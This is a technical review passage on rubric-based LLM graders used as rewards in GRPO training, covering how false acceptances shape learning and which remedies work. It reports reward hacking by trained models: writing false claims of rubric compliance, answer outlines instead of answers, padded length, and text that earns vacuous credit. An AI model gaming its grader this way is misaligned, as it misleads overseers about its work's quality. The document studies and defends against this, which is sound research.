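When developers use a grader's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, each false acceptance makes the model being trained slightly more likely to write the same kind of answer again. The harm depends more on whether the model can learn to write answers that the grader wrongly accepts than on how often the grader makes this mistake.

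### Scoring each response against its group

The training studies that use rubrics mostly rely on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the grader scores each of them, and each response receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

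If a grader adds the same bonus to every response in the group, the mean rises by that bonus and no advantage changes. Such uniform leniency would inflate a benchmark score but have no effect on training. A false acceptance does change the advantages, because it raises the reward of one failing response without raising that of a passing one.

Suppose one response in a group of four is good and three are bad. The grader always accepts good work (a TPR of 1) but rejects only a quarter of bad work (a TNR of 0.25), and its errors are independent. It accepts all three bad responses with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. All four responses then have the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

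| Bad responses accepted | Probability | Advantage of the good response | Advantage of each accepted bad response | Advantage of each rejected bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| 1 | 14.1% | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 42.2% | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 0 | 0 | – |

A perfect grader would produce the first row every time. This grader does so less than 2% of the time, and in 56% of groups it reinforces at least one bad response exactly as strongly as the good one. On average, the good response's advantage is 0.41 instead of 1.73.

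On average, the advantages still favor the good response. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would get exactly 25% of its proper advantage, which is the grader's discrimination (TPR + TNR − 1). *Checking the Checkers* gives the general result that subtracting the group's mean removes the false acceptance rate as a constant and leaves the true signal multiplied by discrimination. A strict grader with a TPR of 0.25 and a TNR of 1 has the same discrimination. It would reject the good response along with the bad ones 75% of the time, leaving the group tied, but it would never reinforce a bad response.

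Averages can hide a difference between those two graders. *Checking the Checkers* covers a code-generation experiment in which researchers flipped rewards at random while keeping discrimination at 0.3. The model ended at 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Real errors within a group are probably not independent, since all the responses answer the same question. If the grader in the example accepted either all three bad responses or none, ties would rise from 42% to 75%. For rule-based answer checkers, *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between failures in groups of eight, although some of that may reflect how hard the questions were. Some training methods discard tied groups, which saves computation but doesn't recover what the model could have learned from them.

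A rubric with many criteria makes exact ties rarer, but leniency still compresses the differences between scores. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches those differences out again, along with the grader's random errors. On the earlier ten-criterion rubric, a grader with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% scores a response that meets seven criteria only 0.42 points higher, on average, than one that meets five. Random errors typically move each score by about a point, so much of what the model learns from such a pair is noise.

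### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Noise in the reward mostly slows learning. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was right. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

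The results are much worse when something in the response triggers the error. In another experiment, on arithmetic problems, the checker wrongly passed responses containing the trigger "python". The model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the success rate stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

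The size of the loss in that experiment depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training. A model can't be rewarded for a phrase it never writes, but if it writes the phrase occasionally and reliably earns credit for it, GRPO will make the phrase more common.

Leniency towards partly right work has a trigger in this sense, because it depends on what the response contains. A grader that accepts any mention of the right topic rewards models for mentioning it, which they already do.

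### False credit that grows during training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this process by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric, and sampling 16 responses per prompt. They trained twice on each subject with otherwise identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. The panel never supplied rewards. The researchers then took the criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the point-weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

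| Training grader | Subject | New credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 around the middle of the run, then fell to 0.36 near the end. Larger models had the same problem. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 earned higher panel scores, but their share of false new credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

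The measure covers only new credit, so it would rise once real improvements ran out, even if the amount of false credit stayed constant. It is therefore better evidence of what the model is learning at each stage than of how much of its total score is false. Each configuration also had only one training run.

The damage also showed up on HealthBench, an outside test graded by GPT-4.1. The model trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader raised the score to 0.316. The weaker grader still produced about 60% of the stronger one's improvement, and stopping at step 200 would have produced more.

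When a strong model compared responses without any rubric, it rated the trained models below the untrained one in all four runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. The difference, about 1.3 points in each subject, is a rough estimate of how much of the decline came from using the weaker grader. The rest may come from the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should contain.

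A developer who watched only the training reward wouldn't have known when to stop, because the reward peaked at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the same model was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped narrowing midway through the run, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

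The same test showed that the training had taught the model little. When given the medical rubric, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice what training achieved without the rubric.

### What the grader wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues divided the three types of false credit described earlier into six narrower ones. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the error happened, leaving out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences.

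| What the grader accepted | Share of false credit |
|---|---|
| One required element when the criterion asked for two | 32.9% |
| Fewer items than the criterion asked for | About 3% |
| A claim that the response implied but never stated | 17.9% |
| A claim without the reason, contrast or qualifier required | 16.6% |
| A related but different concept | About 8% |
| The right general topic without the specific claim | 21.1% |

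The first type was the most common even though the grading prompt told the grader to answer "false" if any part of a criterion was missing. (It made an exception for examples introduced by phrases such as "for example".)

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed between subjects or during training. The models being trained wrote more of the kind of text that half meets a criterion, and apparently didn't discover a special trick. Their responses also became 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini in medicine, and 2.8 times as long under GPT-OSS-120B. A longer answer touches on more topics, which would give a lenient grader more to credit.

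The panel's verdicts sometimes differ from those of experts. On about 3,200 expert-labelled criteria in each of medicine and science, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, an agreement measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. The two training graders look close on this test: GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. One explanation is that the test used responses from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Another is that GPT-OSS-120B judges by similar standards to the panel, so comparing it with the panel revealed fewer of its errors. The HealthBench results favour the first explanation, though the grader there was also a language model.

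### Error rates before training

*Checking the Checkers* cites this study as evidence that most errors by graders using rubrics are false positives. It reports 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for a weak grader on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. The grader is GPT-4o-mini, whose science figures were given earlier. All four figures come from Mahmoud and colleagues' test of it on responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote before training, using the panel's majority vote as the reference.

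The quoted figures are shares of all verdicts. In medicine, for example, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts, and 82.9, 10.3 and 6.8 add up to 100. The figures are easy to misread because *Checking the Checkers* elsewhere defines the false positive rate as the share of incorrect responses that a checker accepts.

Converting them to a TPR and a TNR requires knowing what share of the criteria the responses truly met. The panel's scores for the untrained model suggest about 25% in medicine and 30% in science. These scores are weighted by points and count a criterion as met only when the panel was unanimous, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

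| Subject | False acceptances, share of all verdicts | False rejections, share of all verdicts | Estimated TPR | Estimated TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | 73% | 86% |
| Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 85% | 72% |

By these estimates, GPT-4o-mini was lenient on science but strict on medicine. It made more false acceptances in medicine only because most criteria were unmet. The conclusion about medicine holds if the responses truly met less than about 40% of the criteria.

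Yet false credit grew most in the medical run, from 39% to 65% of new credit. A developer who had measured both rates beforehand would have found no lean towards acceptance, but the model still learned to collect credit it hadn't earned. GPT-4o-mini made two to four times as many false acceptances as GPT-OSS-120B before training, and about seven times as many during training. The two counts use slightly different rules, but error rates on ordinary responses seem to understate a grader's errors once a model adapts to it.

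### Credit that survives without the content

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested directly whether credit depends on the required content. In their opening example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still marks the criterion as met, which they call "vacuous credit".

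GPT-5.5 made two separate edits of each of 1,000 responses that had received credit on a criterion during training. One edit deleted everything that met the criterion but kept the generic statements around it. The other did the reverse.

| Grader | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

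With GPT-4o-mini, deleting what the criterion asked for lowered scores by only 11 points more than deleting filler did. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did better but still kept more than two-thirds of its awards.

An 82% false acceptance rate is far higher than the estimate of about 14% for GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics. The rubrics and prompts differed, but the larger reason is probably the choice of responses. The 14% was measured on all the criteria an untrained model failed to meet, including those it came nowhere near meeting. The 82% was measured only on responses that the grader had already credited, after the required content was deleted and the surrounding text left intact. Some of these responses may never have contained that content, in which case the deletion changed nothing. Neither figure is the grader's "real" error rate. Training moves a model's output from the first kind of response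 towards the second, because the second kind receives more unearned credit.

Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these graders. In both runs the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger graders fell.

A single false award can reverse what the model learns from a response. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 of the first score is vacuous credit. The mean is 0.55, so training reinforces the first response. Without the vacuous credit, that response would score 0.4, below the corrected mean of 0.5, and training would discourage it. The correction also changes the advantages of the other three.

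The proposed remedy, MetaRubric, has the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the response fulfils it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion, so missing content lowers the credit even when the other two scores are high. During training, the method also rewords unclear criteria, gives more weight to those the model keeps failing, and checks whether a small separate model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

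Compared with ordinary GRPO, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe answers. Those answers have a fixed key, so the improvement can't come from a lenient grader. But this comparison tests all of MetaRubric's changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence checks. Removing only those checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points and the related image model's score on dental X-ray questions by 2.6. Dr. GRPO, which changes how training calculates the update but not the grading, scored 13.3 on hard HealthBench, compared with 13.0 for MetaRubric. Each method had only one training run, so differences this small could be chance.

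### Groups in which every response gets full marks

A model can also learn to tailor its answers to the grader. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*OPD Before RL*, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated answers from a stronger teacher that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. In the second, the model wrote its own answers and learned, token by token, which continuations were more likely according to a teacher that could see the rubric.

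After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the first model had a mean score of 0.830. In 41.2% of groups, all eight responses received full credit, so their rubric scores no longer differed. (This figure is close to the 42% in the worked example only by coincidence, because the ties there came from random errors.) Length penalties and other reward terms could still differ, so in those groups the model was learning only from terms unrelated to the rubric.

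When all eight responses received full marks, they often weren't all good. One prompt asked for the derivation of a formula from statistical physics. The response stated that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. It received a perfect score. The second model's response to the same prompt gave actual formulas and received 0.648.

A keyword search found claims of this kind in 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's. When Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged responses again, quoting evidence for each credit, the first model's mean fell to 0.404, while the second's went from 0.894 to 0.889.

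Both models had the same grader and rubrics, so the grader's leniency alone can't explain why only one of them exploited it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained occasional claims of compliance, that the first model learned to make such claims by imitation, and that reinforcement learning then made them more frequent. This fits the experiments with planted triggers, in which a model had to produce the trigger occasionally before training could reinforce it.

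Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run without it, the model learned to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes such as one to discuss the performance implications, and the grader gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, 42.6% of responses were outlines like this, and regrading cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

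### Cheap graders that trained good models

Developers may not need the most accurate grader available. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 candidate graders and selected 12. They used these to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on HealthBench, and to train the largest on PRBench's legal and financial questions. They measured how well each grader agreed with three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and also scored the trained models.

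A grader's agreement with the references didn't fully predict how well the model it trained would score. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references better than Grok 4.20 did, yet on the mixed set of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions, the model it trained scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46. The model trained by Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45. Across all the tests, Gemma 4 26B came within one point, on average, of the best grader available for each, at about 1% of what grading with the references would have cost.

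Very weak graders did harm. LFM2 24B had the lowest agreement of the graders discussed, with an F1 of 0.54 on the hard HealthBench questions. After training with it, the smallest Qwen3 model ended well below its untrained score, although the largest still improved a little. Graders with reasonable agreement could also do harm. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of about 0.76 as a grader on those questions, the same as Gemma 4 26B, but the 8B model trained on its verdicts ended below its untrained score.

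F1 can't show whether leniency explains that difference, because it counts false acceptances and false rejections equally. It is usually defined as twice the number of correct "met" verdicts, divided by that doubled number plus the number of errors. Suppose 50 of 100 criteria are truly met. A grader that accepts all 50, along with 31 of the 50 unmet ones, has an F1 of 100 / 131, or 0.76. A grader that accepts 31 of the met criteria and none of the unmet ones has an F1 of 62 / 81, or 0.77. Only the first would give a model credit for unmet criteria, which the model could learn to exploit. Plesner and colleagues also calculated precision and recall, which would distinguish these graders, but they based their main comparison on F1.

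F1 also doesn't account for the points attached to each criterion, and it is calculated on a fixed set of responses. GRPO depends on how a grader ranks several responses to the same prompt, and those responses change during training. Plesner and colleagues note both limits and say they didn't study which errors cause which outcomes.

Plesner and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than the titles suggest. GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader in the reward-hacking study, is an open model, so a developer can avoid a bad grader without paying for a frontier one. The effects are also similar in size. On HealthBench, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B added about four points by the end of training. Plesner and colleagues' two low-cost choices trailed the best grader by one to three points on average, though the cheaper one trailed by about six in one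 setting.

Both studies would miss any false acceptance that the training grader shares with the references. This matters more for Plesner and colleagues, who judged the trained models only by rubric scores from other language models. If a model learned to write text that only partly meets a criterion, and the references also credited that text, its score would rise and the training would look successful. Averaging three references helps only if their mistakes differ, and *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine frontier graders provide about as much independent information as two.

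Mahmoud and colleagues found a gap like this in their medical run with the better grader. When given the rubric, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%.

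## What makes graders less lenient, and at what cost

Making a grader reject more bad work is easy, but it can make the grader worse at telling good work from bad. Suppose a program randomly changes 30% of the yeses to noes for the example grader, which has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. The TNR rises to 47.5%, but the TPR falls to 67.2%, and discrimination (TPR + TNR − 1) falls from 0.21 to 0.15.

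A useful remedy has to do more than exchange false acceptances for false rejections. Both error rates are needed to show this, but several published tests give only one of them or their average. Even a real gain in discrimination may come only from moving a badly placed threshold, and such gains stop once the threshold is in the right place.

### Strict instructions

Peng and colleagues tested two versions of a short paragraph added to their standard grading prompt. The strict version instructed the grader to answer yes only if the response met the criterion explicitly and completely, and no if the evidence was implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version instructed it to accept paraphrases and equivalent wording. Six models graded a fifth of the cases under each version. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy from the standard prompt, in percentage points.

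| Grader | Coding logs, strict | Coding logs, flexible | Research reports, strict | Research reports, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

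On coding logs, the strict paragraph helped three graders and hurt three. Qwen3.5-27B's discrimination rose by about 0.24 and Kimi K2.6's fell by about 0.18, twice the changes in their balanced accuracy.

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. Shifts in the graders' thresholds for saying yes would also explain most of the pattern. A grader that is too lenient should improve under strict instructions and get worse under flexible ones, as Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B did. A grader whose threshold is already about right should get worse under both, as the first three in the table did. Only Seed 2.0 Pro doesn't fit this explanation, because it improved slightly under both.

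A change in threshold could explain even the largest gain. Qwen3.5-27B had a balanced accuracy of 74% on the full set of coding logs. A grader with a TPR of 98.5% and a TNR of 49.5% would have the same score, and moving its threshold to neutral would bring both rates to about 86%, a gain of 12 points with no gain in ability. The starting rates in this example are invented because the published results for this experiment give only balanced accuracy.

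The experiment also had few of the cases that matter most, those where the right answer was "no". If the share of unmet criteria matched the full set, there were only about 29 among its 169 coding cases. The overall score gives equal weight to four categories of criterion, and one of them, planning, had only 18 cases, of which perhaps three were unmet. Changing one verdict on those three would move the overall score by about 4 points. Repeated runs of the same grader typically differed by about a point or less, so the larger changes aren't just randomness in the grader's output, but a different set of logs could still give quite different results.

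The strict paragraph changed scores on research reports by only −4.0 to +1.0 points. It may have added little because the standard prompt for reports already included an instruction to answer no if a report only partly addressed the criterion. A strict instruction takes almost no effort to write, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will help a particular grader.

### Worked examples in the prompt

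Wu and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt for grading edited charts. They report the TNR of five graders with and without the examples, but the TPR only without them. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those figures, show the TPR at which discrimination would be unchanged and the TPR expected if the examples moved only the grader's threshold.

| Grader | TNR, no examples | TNR, four examples | TPR, no examples | TPR at which discrimination is unchanged | TPR if only the threshold moved |
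|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 84.3% | 95.1% | 74.8% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.6% | 58.1% | 84.0% | 80.5% | 82% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.9% | 32.2% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 32.6% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 78% |

With the examples, Gemini 3 Pro rejected about 35 more of the 172 bad charts. Its true positive rate (TPR) with the examples, the share of good charts it accepted, is missing, so it is unclear whether they helped overall. If only its threshold moved, it would now reject about 16% of the good charts instead of 5%, and its discrimination would still rise from 0.59 to 0.69. If its TPR stayed above 84%, the examples also made it better at telling good charts from bad ones. If its TPR fell below 75%, they did more harm than good.

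The choice of examples could also matter. If most of them end in a rejection, a grader may learn that charts are usually bad and rate all of them lower. Including good charts with harmless differences would guard against that and teach the grader what not to penalise.

The examples didn't help LLaVA-Critic-R1, which its developers had trained to criticise other models' work. That training appears to have made it more lenient. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepted 56.4% of the good edits and rejected 58.7% of the bad ones. LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 77.3% and rejected 32.6%, so discrimination fell from 0.15 to 0.10. On reproduced charts, the base model rejected 32.7% of the bad ones and the trained critic only 9.4%.

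### Quoted evidence

Requiring a grader to point to the passage that meets a criterion should make it harder for the grader to credit something the response never states. Wang and colleagues used this rule to compare their trained models. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer and had to quote the supporting text for criteria about content. The researchers also instructed it not to give credit for merely claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. They checked the quotations against the answer before adding up the points.

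The scores they report with this procedure compare training methods, not grading methods, so they don't show the grader's TPR or TNR. Their regrading experiment halved the mean score of the model that had learned to claim compliance. But the new instructions explicitly denied credit for such claims, which alone could account for much of the fall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quotation.

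The other model in that experiment lost almost nothing under the stricter rules. But the researchers regraded only its flagged responses, which were 1.7% of its output, so the result is very weak evidence about how many good answers the rules would wrongly reject.

The kinds of false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues counted suggest what a quotation rule could fix. It should work best on claims that a response implies but never states, such as the unmentioned expansion valve, because the grader would have no sentence to quote. It should help less with the most common kind, in which the response supplied only one of two required elements, because the grader can quote the element that is present, and checking that the quotation is genuine won't show that the other is missing.

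The rule also causes false rejections. A response may meet a criterion through several scattered remarks, none of which is convincing when quoted alone. A criterion that requires something to be absent, such as avoiding any mention of hidden instructions, has no supporting passage to quote. Wang and colleagues limited the requirement to criteria about content, which avoids some of these cases. For penalty criteria, the rule has to require evidence for the right verdict. If the grader must quote the fault before deducting points, it will make fewer false accusations but may miss more faults.

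### Repeated votes

Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors. Peng and colleagues found that using five votes instead of one raised balanced accuracy on coding logs by up to 4.3 points, and that further votes added little. On research reports, the gains were about a point at most.

Voting can't remove an error that the grader makes consistently. A majority of three votes is right 64.8% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only 21.6% of the time if each has a 30% chance. GPT-OSS-120B gave the wrong verdict more often than the right one on 19.8% of the coding cases. On those cases, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of nine was never right. The model's balanced accuracy was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

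Wu and colleagues also tried up to nine votes. Voting helped GPT-5.2 on edited charts and Gemini 3 Pro on reproduced ones, but most of the open models hardly improved or got slightly worse. A lenient grader that usually accepts a particular fault will accept it more reliably after a vote.

The share of yeses estimates the grader's probability of answering yes, and a developer could require a share higher than half before accepting. Suppose a grader answers yes 90% of the time on an unmet criterion and 98% of the time on a met one. If a pass requires nine yeses out of nine, the unmet criterion passes 39% of the time and the met one 83%. The gap grows from 8 points to 44, but this takes nine calls and produces many more false rejections. A developer who can read the model's probability of "yes" directly could apply a similar cut-off in a single call.

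These figures are invented, and both studies used only simple majorities. The method also works only if the grader answers yes at least slightly less often for unmet criteria than for met ones. If it answers yes every time for both, no cut-off will separate them.

### The minority veto

Jain and colleagues had 14 different models judge each comment on a student's program, and rejected the comment if at least four of them called it invalid. The number of "valid" votes is a rough score for the comment, and this veto raises the cut-off for accepting it from eight votes, a simple majority, to eleven if every model has voted.

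The veto had a TPR of 95.5% and a TNR of 30.9%. The majority had a TNR of 19.2%, and its TPR isn't given. Even if the majority accepted every valid comment, its discrimination would be 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the veto, so the veto was better at telling valid comments from invalid ones and didn't just reject more comments. It rejected about 53 more of the 453 invalid comments than the majority did, but it also wrongly rejected about 248 of the 5,520 valid ones.

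The four-vote veto still missed more than two-thirds of the bad comments, and it did worse on discrimination than one of its own members, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest of the 14 models, which scored 0.37. The researchers chose four votes because that number gave the most accurate estimate of each model's share of valid comments. After they repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts, the veto's largest error across six models was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote.

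That accuracy comes largely from errors that cancel out. The veto wrongly accepts about 313 invalid comments and wrongly rejects about 248 valid ones, so its total is nearly right. These errors balance only because more than nine comments in ten are valid. A model whose comments were valid half the time would score about 82% under the same rule. The four-vote setting is therefore specific to this panel and this base rate, and choosing it took the same human labels that any other calibration would need.

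The veto handled missing verdicts better than the majority rule did. The majority rule counts a comment as invalid unless eight graders call it valid, so missing verdicts push comments towards rejection. The rule's largest error before the repairs was 14.8 points. The veto needs "invalid" votes to reject a comment, so a missing verdict doesn't count against it.

A stricter veto could catch more invalid comments, up to a limit. All 14 graders missed the same 26% of invalid comments by one figure in the paper and 29% by another, so a single-vote veto would have a TNR of about 71% to 74%. All 14 correctly labelled only about 58% of the valid comments, so the same veto might reject as many as 42% of them. Its discrimination would be about 0.3 or slightly more. The panel would go from very lenient to rather harsh, with the individual graders unchanged.

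### Correcting the average score

An evaluator who only needs to know how often a model succeeds can leave the verdicts alone and correct their average. Earlier, the measured pass rate m followed from the true pass rate g and the grader's two rates. Grouping the terms that contain g gives

m = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and solving for g gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

g = (m + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

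The numerator removes the credit that a model with no correct answers would get, and dividing by the denominator rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. For the example grader, a measured score of 85.5% gives (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.21, or 50%, which is the true rate.

The stretching also magnifies any error in the grader's estimated rates. The same measured score corresponds to a true pass rate of 66% if the TNR is really 35%, and about 5% if it is 15%. A ten-point error in the TNR could come from labelling too few bad answers, from mistakes in the human labels, or from a model whose errors are easier or harder to spot. The effect is much smaller for strong models. A measured score of 94.4% corresponds to a true pass rate of 92.5% if the TNR is 25%, and about 95% if it is 35%.

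Lee and colleagues therefore add an interval that reflects the uncertainty in all three measured quantities. Suppose the grader has judged n answers, and people have labelled n₀ bad answers and n₁ good ones to measure its rates. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)²

With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the example grader's corrected score of 50% is uncertain by about 25 points either way. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from estimating the TNR. Grading a million more answers would reduce the uncertainty only to about 22 points, because it would not improve the estimates of the grader's rates.

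Lee and colleagues tested the intervals in simulations with their example grader, which has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%. With 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except where the grader's two kinds of error canceled out.

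They also tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose the better of two anonymous replies. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes to measure its error rates. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the 95% intervals were between 18 and 27 points wide, which is often too wide to separate two models.

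### When to label the answers directly

Anyone who can label 200 answers to calibrate a grader could instead label 200 answers from the model being tested. If the true pass rate is 50%, those labels would give an interval of about 7 points either way, compared with 25 points from the lenient grader.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the grader is worth using. If it can judge an unlimited number of answers and its TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the most favourable case, when the true pass rate is near 50%. With both rates at 90%, the grader is worth using only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true pass rate of 92.5%, both rates would have to be about 94%. Lee and colleagues measured several graders on Chatbot Arena, and none reached the required accuracy.

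The comparison assumes that the labels are used for only one evaluation. An evaluator who reuses the same calibration for 20 models spreads the labelling cost over all of them, whereas direct labelling needs new labels for each model. Reuse is only safe if the grader's two rates stay the same from model to model.

The labels should go where they reduce uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues offer a shortcut for dividing them between good and bad answers, but it assumes that both of the grader's rates are close to 100%. For the example grader at a true pass rate of 50%, the shortcut calls for about 73 bad answers per 100 good ones, while the variance formula calls for about 220. With 200 labels, using the shortcut increases the uncertainty only slightly, from roughly 23 points to 26, but it favors good answers when it should favor bad ones for the graders that need correcting most.

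The Rogan–Gladen estimate works even if the calibration set and the test set have different shares of good answers. This is an advantage over a simpler method, used in the popular statistical framework of prediction-powered inference, that measures how much the grader overstates scores on labelled answers and subtracts that amount. On labelled answers that are 92.5% correct, the example grader overstates the score by only 1.9 points. Subtracting this from its test-set score of 85.5% leaves 83.6%, although the model being tested is right only half the time. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 50%.

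The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. The model described earlier was right half the time but scored 90.5% because its mistakes were harder to spot. A correction that assumed the usual TNR of 25% would estimate its accuracy at 74%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, then correcting each group and averaging the results. That handles differences an evaluator can anticipate, but it leaves fewer labels for each group. It also wouldn't fix a calibration made before training if the model then learned to write answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

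### Estimating many graders at once

Jain and colleagues apply the same equation to all their models together. Each of the 14 models wrote comments and graded the comments from all 14, which gives 196 measured shares of "valid" verdicts. They then use regression to find the 14 true shares, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs that best reproduce those 196 numbers.

The regression can't determine the true shares from the verdicts alone. For each grader, the measured share is a straight-line function of the true share, so the regression can squeeze or shift all its estimates of the true shares and adjust the graders' rates to compensate. Good comments judged by accurate graders can therefore produce the same numbers as worse comments judged by lenient graders. Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points.

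Labelled comments from even one model reduce that ambiguity. The regression penalises estimates that differ from the human labels, and it weights errors in the TNR ten times as heavily as errors in the TPR. With labelled comments from one model, it did about as well as the best veto, and with comments from five, the maximum error fell to 1.2 points.

The regression's 1.2 is an average of six errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 was the largest of six. Only six models had human labels, so the researchers calibrated on five and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each model. Even the least successful choice of five labelled models gave a smaller error than the best veto did on the unrepaired data.

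The six models also had very similar shares of valid comments, between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of them and 86.5% for the sixth. Ignoring the graders and guessing that each model would match the average of the other five would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, but a more convincing test would include a model with many more bad comments, where leniency distorts scores most.

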